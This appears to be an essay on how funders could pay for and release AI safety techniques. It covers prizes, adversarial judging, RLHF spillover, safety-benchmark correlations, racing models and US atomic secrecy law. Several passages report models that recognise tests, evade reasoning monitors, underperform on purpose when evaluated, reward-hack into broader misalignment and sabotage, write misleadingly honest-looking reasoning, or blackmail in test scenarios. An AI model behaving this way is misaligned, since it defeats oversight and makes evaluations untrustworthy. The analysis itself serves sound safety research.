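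In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the change. The evidence comes from a run outside any product, and the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

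OpenAI's results from November 2026 raise the problem of models that notice when they are being tested. Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But OpenAI reported in its system card, a safety report on the models, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

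These findings make the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model acts improperly in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, testers will see improper actions in 8 percent of all tests. If its successor recognises 60 percent, they will see only 4 percent, even though the successor behaves no better in real use. The developer could claim a prize for halving the rate. OpenAI's models may well have improved, but the workplace score alone cannot show whether they did. A sponsor would also need to measure how often the model recognised the test. One of the SafeBench winners could help, since it uses more than 13,000 questions to measure how well a model understands its own situation.

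### Hidden tests and independent replication

Secret tests work best when the judges have created the fault themselves, because they then know the right answer and can score entries without dispute. In a contest that opened in 2023, organisers planted four secret triggers in an image-recognition model and offered $1,000 for each one. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports that two entrants found all four, two found three and one found one.

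Even so, knowing the answer doesn't always make it clear whether a method has succeeded. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a contest in which researchers had to work out the rule used to label a model's training data. The winning team did not find the rule. It explained how the model worked and argued that nobody could realistically recover the original rule from it. A strict scoring program would have failed the team, but the organiser accepted the argument and paid out. This was sensible, because a model may learn something different from what its makers intended.

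When many teams take the same test, some may score well by luck. If 1,000 teams guessed on 100 yes-or-no questions, the luckiest would probably get about 66 right. On 1,000 questions, the luckiest would get only about 55 percent. A sponsor therefore needs a large test and should limit how often teams can see their scores. ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, received 15,154 entries in 2025, which came from 1,455 teams according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The organisers keep the final puzzles private and changed how they report scores to make it harder for teams to tune their programs to the test.

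Keeping test questions secret does much less to stop models from recognizing that they are being tested. A model that has never seen a particular question may still notice that the company in the scenario has an implausible name, or that the chance to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. Dish, an add-on for Petri, reduces this risk, and judges could go further by basing tests on records of real use. Developers would have to provide those records, many of which contain customers' private data.

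Independent replication can show whether a method or finding holds beyond the laboratory that reported it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly, for example by sabotaging work. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiments with open models. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared only in some tests.

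This does not prove Anthropic wrong, because the institute used different models and coding tasks. The difference still matters to a prize sponsor, because a method that prevents the problem at Anthropic may be worth less to a developer whose models rarely have it. The replication also found a behavior that Anthropic had not described. When the researchers added a common penalty for straying too far from the original model, their models still cheated but wrote reasoning that suggested an honest attempt. A sponsor that had checked only Anthropic's original measurements would have missed this.

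### Delayed payment

Paying later gives judges time to see whether a technique still works on more capable models and whether other developers adopt it. Delaney also argues that if the sponsor's investments are growing quickly, a prize due in several years costs much less in today's money, perhaps less than half. A reader pointed out that entrants make the same calculation. If everyone can double their money in a year, a $2 million prize next year is worth no more to an entrant than $1 million now. The sponsor gains only if its investments grow faster than the entrants' could.

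That comparison will usually be unfavorable for small teams. If a start-up needs a return of 50 percent a year to satisfy its investors, a $10 million prize in three years is worth about $3 million to it today, even if it is certain to win. A compromise would be to pay half the prize when the technique passes its first test and the rest one year later, if it still works on newer models. That would be worth about $8.3 million to the same start-up.

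Another reader proposed a $1 billion "rolling hindsight" prize. For each of ten years, juries would reward whoever had done most that year to make things go well. They would judge each year's work annually for the following ten years, awarding $10 million each time. A technique overlooked at first could still win in its eighth year, and one that looked good at first but later failed would stop earning. However, researchers would have to guess what future juries would value. They would also need to believe that the money would still be there, so Delaney recommends a reputable fund with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

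The Alignment Research Center has tried retrospective payment on a tiny scale. When it announced its 2022 contest, it gave a total of $11,000 to four people who had already made proposals (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). Such payments cannot have caused the work they reward, so they help only if they lead other people to expect the same treatment, which would take many years of reliable awards. A laboratory deciding whether to give up a valuable secret would probably want a contract instead.

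### Adversarial judges

Judges can also pay people to make a technique fail. In a 2025 Amazon contest, some teams built automated attackers that tried to get unsafe output from AI coding models, while others built defences. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon penalised defenders for blocking too much. Any safety prize needs a similar rule, because a model that refuses every request will pass almost any test for harm. Amazon also gave each team $250,000 in sponsorship, a form of push funding.

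Attackers are especially useful when a model can tell it is being tested, because they can keep changing a scenario until the model no longer recognises it as a test. In the gpt-oss contest, ndurner found cases in which the model deliberately did worse because it had noticed it was being evaluated. A fixed test would probably have recorded these cases as a lack of ability.

A sponsor could make payment depend on adversarial testing. For example, it could announce a provisional winner of a $10 million prize and give attackers sixty days to find a serious failure. A confirmed failure would cancel the award and earn the attacker $500,000. The developer would then have a strong reason to bribe any attacker who succeeded, much as a patent owner could pay accomplices in Kremer's auction. The sponsor would therefore need several teams of attackers and would have to hide their identities from the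 developer. Even then, sixty days without a failure would show only that these attackers had not found one.

Attackers testing a training method would need models trained with and without it. To produce them, an outside judge would have to learn the method, which a laboratory will not allow unless it trusts the judge. Some contest rules would require even wider disclosure. ARC Prize, for example, requires teams to publish their solutions before receiving official scores. This is a good way to spread results among academics and hobbyists, but a laboratory would have to give up its secret for only a chance of winning. A safety prize could instead rely on confidential testing, as France did in 1839, and require publication only from a winner that accepted the money.

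## Human feedback training, a safety technique that also made models more useful

Even a fair prize for a safety technique that works can have an unwanted effect, because publishing the technique may also make AI models more capable, for good or harm. The best-documented case of this capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Alignment researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into products with hundreds of millions of users.

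### How human feedback training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it a great deal, but not to be helpful. If a user asks it for a poem about frogs, it may continue with a list of other poems to write, because such lists are common in its training text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a set of models called InstructGPT, describes a way to fix this:

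1. Contractors write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many further requests, and contractors rank them from best to worst.
3. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. It does this by giving each answer a score.
4. The language model answers more requests and the reward model scores the results. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that step 1 produced.

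If the reward model scores answer A d points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The model can then score as many answers as the training needs without anyone reading them.

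Alignment researchers wanted a method like this because nobody can write down a formula for what people want. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, thought the simplest plausible approach was to have people judge what an AI system does and train it on their judgements. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 expected this to need far too much human time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that it did not. People watched pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the better one. Training with 5,000 choices took about five hours of human work, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano saw this as a first step towards methods in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone.

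The method's commercial value became clear when OpenAI applied it to language models. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer could therefore please users more with a model less than a hundredth of the size and much cheaper to run. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time.

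The small model was better than the large one at working out what a user wanted and doing it, though it did not know more. When the researchers put a few worked examples in front of each request to GPT-3, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85 to 71 percent, so skilled users could already get some of the benefit by writing better prompts. Human feedback training extended that benefit to users without that skill. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

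### The dispute over its effect on safety

Christiano defended research on human feedback training (RLHF) in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The essay mainly argues that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, partly because a working system lets them see where the method fails. Christiano also thought the spillover was small, because imitating good answers, as in step 1, worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to their profits. The essay adds that avoiding the method would have left people underestimating what models could do, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. Christiano's wild guess was that their work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

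Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought this figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase only 2 to 5 percent. Their estimates of the effect turned out to be fairly close. Christiano thought that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen. Habryka's estimate was higher mainly because he expected the new money to go to companies trying to build general AI and more companies to join the race.

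Those estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole. How much of the effect was due to human feedback depends on whether OpenAI could have built a similar product without it. Christiano thought so, and credited ChatGPT's success more to its being free, easy to use and designed for conversation. OpenAI had also released two versions of GPT-3.5 that could be roughly compared, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. Habryka pointed instead to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, while another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. This evidence is weak because neither company had published enough about its training to settle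 the question. But it suggests that the method's main commercial benefit may have been to prevent chatbot behavior that would embarrass the company, which is also part of what makes it a safety technique.

Another critic argued that the safety researchers' work either made no difference, because companies would have developed the method anyway, or did harm by making models more capable. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to weigh a technique's harm against its benefits. This seems right, and it also applies to paying for release. If a payment brings a technique out one year early, the payer has bought only that year of safety benefits and spillover.

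Some critics also worry that human feedback hides problems instead of solving them, because an answer only has to look good to earn a reward. Christiano accepted that this happens, but pointed out that researchers can still study models trained without the method. Christiano also thought the method makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors.

A payer would have found this very hard to foresee. In 2017 the method was a way to teach a program to play Atari games with little human effort, and it did not help produce ChatGPT until five years later. Payment was also unnecessary, because OpenAI published the details of InstructGPT in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

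### How far safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model, report a better safety score and present the gain in capability as safety research. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which was running the SafeBench competition at the time.

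They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted average of the twelve scores that best captured the differences between models. This average accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

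| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
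| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back a user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the tests closest to human feedback training. The negative correlations are more worrying in practice, because they mean that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

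Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. They warned against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark. For example, two common, similar-sounding measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy.

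These correlations compare different models, so they show whether more capable models also get better safety scores. They do not measure capability spillover, which is whether a particular technique makes a model more capable. Testing for spillover requires comparing the same model with and without the technique. The first kind of calibration measure is misleading across models but may work well in that comparison.

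The models in the study are now several generations old, but newer research supports much of what it found. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests of the same trait, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

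One of their examples is BBQ, a popular bias test. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Refusal tests were an exception to the general pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these tests measured caution more than ability.

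Tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, show a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models will use dangerous tools when they have the chance, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. The 2024 study had counted that leaderboard as a test of alignment, which suggests that the division between alignment tests and capability tests is still unsettled.

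Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more academic knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with safe behaviour), and no better or worse at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When newer models were added, for a total of about 40, the correlation with safe behaviour in the fictional scenarios changed to −0.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance to 0.34. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to eighteen. Any correlation from a couple of dozen models, including those in the 2024 table, could therefore be far from the true value.

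A better score on a test of ethical knowledge or truthfulness is weak evidence of a new safety technique, because a larger model would probably score better too. A funder would get much better evidence from a change in a fixed model's behaviour.

### Sorting techniques by the risk of release

Capability spillover is one danger of publishing a safety technique. Another is that the technique may help someone get past a safeguard or build a weapon. A technique can pose either danger without the other:

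| Technique | Does release make models more capable? | Does release help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | A little, if it helps engineers find faults | A little, if the attacker has a copy of the model |
| Misuse classifier | No | Yes, if the release includes the classifier itself |
| Biological-weapons evaluation | Hardly, unless developers train on the questions | From very little to a great deal, depending on the detail |
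| Human feedback training | Yes | Not directly, but it can also train a model for harmful purposes |

These are judgements about typical cases, and a particular technique could belong in a different category. An interpretability tool such as Anthropic's introspection adapters mainly helps people understand an existing model. It could in principle show which parts of a model make it refuse harmful requests, but only someone able to alter the model could use that information. For most such tools, the benefits of publication seem to outweigh the risks.

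A misuse classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers for signs of harmful use. It doesn't make the model more capable, and if it is too strict, it makes the model less useful. The general method for building one is fairly safe to publish, but releasing the finished classifier would let attackers test disguised requests in private until one got through, then use that request on the real service.

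Evaluations for biological weapons vary the most. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the biology section of WMDP as multiple-choice questions about knowledge that correlates with help in making bioweapons, with correct answers counted as unsafe. The section is public, and it gives a rough idea of which models have too much of this knowledge. A more realistic evaluation might ask a model to solve the practical problems that stop amateurs, and its answer key would itself be dangerous. Such a test is a candidate for release to a few trusted developers, since the public gains little from reading it.

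Training methods pose a different problem, because the spillover is often why developers use them. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the capability a developer loses, or the extra effort it spends, by using a safety technique. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with a low tax. The method it proposes adds artificial texts about AI to a model's early training data, needs no new algorithms and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capability. Human feedback training went further and made the product more attractive, so companies had a strong reason to adopt it. A technique with no spillover is safer to publish but may go unused. A funder might then have to pay rivals to adopt it as well as paying the inventor to release it.

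### Gan's model of open publication

Contrary to the assumption so far, spreading capability may not always add risk among companies that are already racing one another, as Gan showed in the earlier model of three laboratories.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule, chosen in the laboratories' joint interest, set the share of computing power each spent on capability research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6 percent. The extra time lowers the risk because safety research continues throughout, so the laboratories know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability.

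Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, before a laboratory will accept the delay. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a cut of about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points. It would also lose ground to its rivals in the contest for commercial leadership, which adds another 7.5 points.

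Now suppose that all three laboratories publish every capability finding immediately. None can get ahead, so the contest and its 7.5 points disappear. Each laboratory's research also advances all three, bringing everyone's profits closer and raising everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each laboratory weighs profit against danger as the whole industry would. The required reduction drops back to 0.25 points, and the laboratories slow to the coordinated pace of 69 months without any rule. The usual argument for patents is that copying discourages research people need, such as drug development, but in Gan's model copying discourages research that is moving too fast.

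The result depends on complete and immediate publication. Gan points out that delayed publication or secret research would give the publisher a head start and bring back part of the contest. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. It defines danger as AI systems escaping their developers' control, so it does not count the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published capabilities.

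The direction of the effect is more reliable than the numbers. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, the model could not reproduce the race it starts from. The laboratories in the model also cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to 0.06 percent, which is close to stopping. Real companies would want to keep improving the products they sell, but the model leaves out income from customers.

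The model therefore gives little support for publishing a single technique in order to slow the race. A method like human feedback training is one finding among thousands, so releasing it would still leave laboratories with plenty of other advantages to race for. Competition intensified in the year after OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper, though probably much more because of ChatGPT's success than because of the paper. The model does suggest that spillover to a close rival is not a pure loss, because it narrows the lead that companies are racing to win. Spillover to companies that are far behind, or to people who want to cause harm, has no such benefit in the model.

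Another of Gan's results applies even to techniques with no spillover. In the model, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by going faster. A 25 percent improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept the same research share. But they raise that share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. A payer should probably expect a released technique to do somewhat less good than tests on a fixed model suggest, though most of the benefit remains.

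### Helping only the careful developers

An older model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), gives a reason to speed some developers up. In it, many developers compete in pairs and tend to copy successful strategies. A developer can follow safety precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and work faster. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

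The outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the chance is below 33 percent, everyone is better off taking the risk. If it is above 78 percent, developers choose to be careful without any outside incentive. Between those figures, everyone would be better off being careful, but careless developers keep winning and others copy them.

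Han and colleagues tested two remedies for that middle range. A careful developer can punish a careless one by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Or it can reward another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff to speed it up, rather than paying a cash prize. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Rewards work only if the help speeds up the receiver more than it slows the giver. In one of their examples, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the receiver gains 3, where an unaided careful developer moves at a speed of 1. By their formula, developers that help one another then do better than careless ones whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 44 percent, compared with 78 percent without help. Punishment usually worked at least as well in the middle range of risk, and rewards beat it only when they slowed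 the giver a lot but sped up the receiver much more. But punishment, unlike rewards, also suppressed fast development when the risk was low and speed was good for everyone. The researchers therefore thought rewards were the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

In Gan's model, laboratories become safer by slowing down, while careful developers in the 2020 model are safe at any speed. This is mainly because the two models treat disasters differently. In Gan's, speed itself adds to the danger, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. In the 2020 model, only the careless developer loses. Gan's assumption better fits a loss of control over very powerful AI, while the 2020 model better fits ordinary failures, such as a product that harms its users and ruins the company that sold it.

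The 2020 model also suggests that an outside funder could usefully cover what a developer loses by helping a competitor, for instance by paying for the engineers' time needed to transfer a training method. In the model, developers that gave help never became common, because careful developers that gave none received help without losing any speed and so always did better. The funder could also require the receiver to meet safety conditions first, so that any spillover went to a careful company. Developers in the model can see whether a competitor took precautions in the previous round, but a funder could not see this from outside and would need the right to inspect the receiver's work before the transfer and for some time after it.

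## Atomic energy awards and secrecy orders: paying for inventions without publishing them

A funder that helps only careful developers could also share techniques that are too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic biological-weapons evaluation. The United States faced a similar problem after 1945, when it wanted its atomic programme to use every relevant invention while keeping those inventions from everyone else.

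With the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, such as the uranium and plutonium in bombs. It also revoked existing patents of this kind. If an invention had other uses, the owner kept the patent for those. Anyone who made a relevant invention had to describe it to the new Atomic Energy Commission, generally within 60 days, or apply for a patent.

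In return, inventors could apply to a Patent Compensation Board for one of three payments:

- Owners could claim "just compensation" for patents that the government had revoked or taken.
- Owners could claim a royalty if the Commission had opened their patents to licensed companies for civilian use.
- Inventors who had reported an invention but had no right to compensation could ask for an award.

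The Commission had to pay just compensation, but it could refuse an award. The Board considered how useful, new and important the invention was, how much federal money had gone into it and how much the government had used it. An owner who thought the compensation too low could take half of it and sue for more. The Board's members were Commission employees, so the Commission, as the buyer, set the price unless a court changed it.

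Congress relaxed these rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies develop atomic energy. The Act limited the ban to inventions useful only in atomic weapons and kept the Board. According to *Incentives & Awards*, a government review from about 1976, Congress also feared that the few contractors with access to secret information would become monopolies. It therefore generally gave the government ownership of inventions made under government contracts and provided for compulsory licences on private patents.

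In about thirty years, the Board received only 38 cases and decided 29. The median case took three years and four months, and one took 18 years. Four major claims concerned reactors and enriched uranium worth billions of dollars, and the government settled all four for less than $1 million in total.

### What Fermi's group received

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Rome discovered that paraffin slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to react with the atoms they meet. The group obtained a US patent on the process in 1940. The reactors that produced plutonium for bombs relied on slow neutrons, so the patent became very valuable. Turchetti (2006), in *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, reconstructs the negotiations from the inventors' letters:

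| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, agrees a price with the group's agent | About $900,000 |
| June 1946 | The group's lawyer offers to accept less | At least $450,000 |
| October 1948 | The agent files a claim for $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expires | $1.9 million |
| August 1950 | The agent sues the government | $10 million |
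| 1951 | The inventors ask for about a third of the 1945 price | About $300,000 |
| July 1953 | The Commission announces a settlement | $300,000 |

The Commission took until June 1948 to write rules for handling claims. A year later its lawyer, Bennett Boskey, argued that the bomb programme had not depended on the patent. He also objected that some of the inventors were still Italian citizens, whose claims the peace treaty with Italy might rule out, and that Fermi sat on the Commission's advisory committee. Less than a month after the $10 million lawsuit, one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union, and the others were soon willing to take almost any offer.

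Secrecy made their position worse. The government knew how it had used the process, but the inventors could not see the evidence or question witnesses about it. Boskey himself wrote that an applicant was "to a considerable extent working in the dark".

Each inventor except Pontecorvo received about $28,000 after tax. The settlement came nearly eight years after Bush had agreed, in 1945, to pay three times as much. Consumer prices had risen by almost half since then, so the settlement was worth less than a quarter of the amount he had agreed to. According to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953), the settlement covered both the partial revocation of the patent and the government's earlier use of the process without a licence.

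Fermi's patent had been public since 1940, so the case is better evidence about payment than about secrecy. But inventors of secret processes did little better. The government got eighteen further patents on Fermi's inventions at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, for a symbolic dollar. The Commission also tried to get the Berkeley patents on plutonium for free before it paid for them. Two physicists in the British programme, Hans von Halban and Lev Kowarski, got better terms by negotiating before they handed over their patents. They more than doubled their salaries and won a promise of 14 percent of the profits.

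### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extends this kind of control to inventions in any field. If the head of a government agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to the patent office's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The office cannot grant the patent while the order is in force. The mildest orders restrict only exports, while the strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. An agency can obtain an order even if the inventor received no public money, though Federation of American Scientists (2016) data show that most orders cover inventions with government support.

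The patent office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It issued 356 of them in the previous twelve months, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders. Each order lasts one year, but agencies renew most of them (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The government lifted only 40 orders in fiscal 2024, and at that rate it would take about 160 years to lift the rest.

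Once the patent office confirms that it would otherwise have granted the patent, the owner can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the secrecy order. Under the U.S. Code, if the two sides cannot agree, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and the owner can sue for the rest. If the agency thinks $400,000 is fair and the owner wants $1 million, the agency can pay up to $300,000 and the owner would have to sue for the other $700,000. The owner must also prove a loss, which is difficult for someone who was never allowed to show the invention to customers. An owner who violates the order by publishing can lose the right to any compensation.

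Payments to private inventors seem rare, though nobody appears to have published a success rate for these claims. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two Michigan inventors, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in December 2015. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* called the settlement a rare payment in the law's 65-year history.

These sums were probably too small and too slow to persuade anyone to disclose an invention. Atomic inventors had to report their work by law, and many worked for the government or its contractors. Companies with more choice seem to have responded differently. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 secrecy orders from the Second World War and found that they kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies also shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the change lasted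 until at least 1960. They may have kept inventing in those fields without applying for patents. An AI laboratory could do this even more easily, because it seldom relies on patents.

### What AI companies already share in confidence

AI companies share some dangerous information without being paid. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had signed an agreement to warn one another about flaws in their models and safeguards, about attackers, and about dangerous abilities they discover. Its members then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The agreement is voluntary, and outsiders cannot see what the companies share.

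Warnings are relatively easy to exchange because each company expects some in return and loses little by sending one. A company can warn its rivals about a new jailbreak without explaining the training method that made its own model resistant. The agreement therefore does much less to spread valuable remedies, so a funder would need to pay for those.

In 2026 two of the members had to decide how much to reveal about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. Later, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December,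 they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

Secrecy harms defenders less in this case than it would with most safety techniques. Organisations can protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work, by moving to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027. A developer, however, can benefit from a secret biological-weapons evaluation only if someone runs it on the developer's model.

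In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond, but thinks slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But the December findings support her argument, since two laboratories separately found weaknesses of this kind within months.

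Secrecy therefore mostly delays the spread of a technique. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the technique for themselves. The chance that it stays secret is 54 percent after one year and 16 percent after three. A funder who pays for restricted release should expect most of the benefit to come early.

### Terms for a paid, restricted release

Suppose a laboratory has built a realistic biological-weapons evaluation and a funder wants other developers to use it. The funder first has to choose the recipients. Under the 1946 Act, contractors could not give anyone access to restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person. A foundation can't order such investigations, but it could require each developer to name the employees who need access, let a security firm check them, and accept inspections. AI companies have some experience vetting outsiders. According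 to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to restrict the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

The evaluation is safest if it is kept in one place. An independent laboratory could hold the questions and answers on computers with no internet connection, test each developer's model there and return only the results. Developers would have to trust the laboratory with their models, or at least with private access to them. A training method is harder to protect because each developer has to use it inside its own systems. The funder could allow copies of the method only on named computers and require a record of everyone who opened a copy.

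A contract would have to let recipients use the technique to test or protect their own models, but forbid them to pass it on or train a model on the dangerous answers. According to *Incentives & Awards*, the US Senate's version of the 1970 clean-air law would have required something similar. Companies would have had to license pollution-control patents, trade secrets and know-how, including blueprints and manuals, to others that needed them to comply. Owners could have charged reasonable royalties and stopped recipients from telling anyone else. The final law covered only patents. A funder could put the Senate's terms into a voluntary contract, with heavy damages for breaking them. Damages matter because a funder cannot take back knowledge from someone who misuses it, the way the Atomic Energy Commission could take back uranium.

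The contract should also end the restriction on a fixed date. The one-year limit on secrecy orders means little if the agencies that want secrecy can keep renewing them. The funder could release the technique after a year unless a panel with no stake in it found that release would still be dangerous. For a biological-weapons evaluation, the panel might release the general design and keep the answer key secret for much longer.

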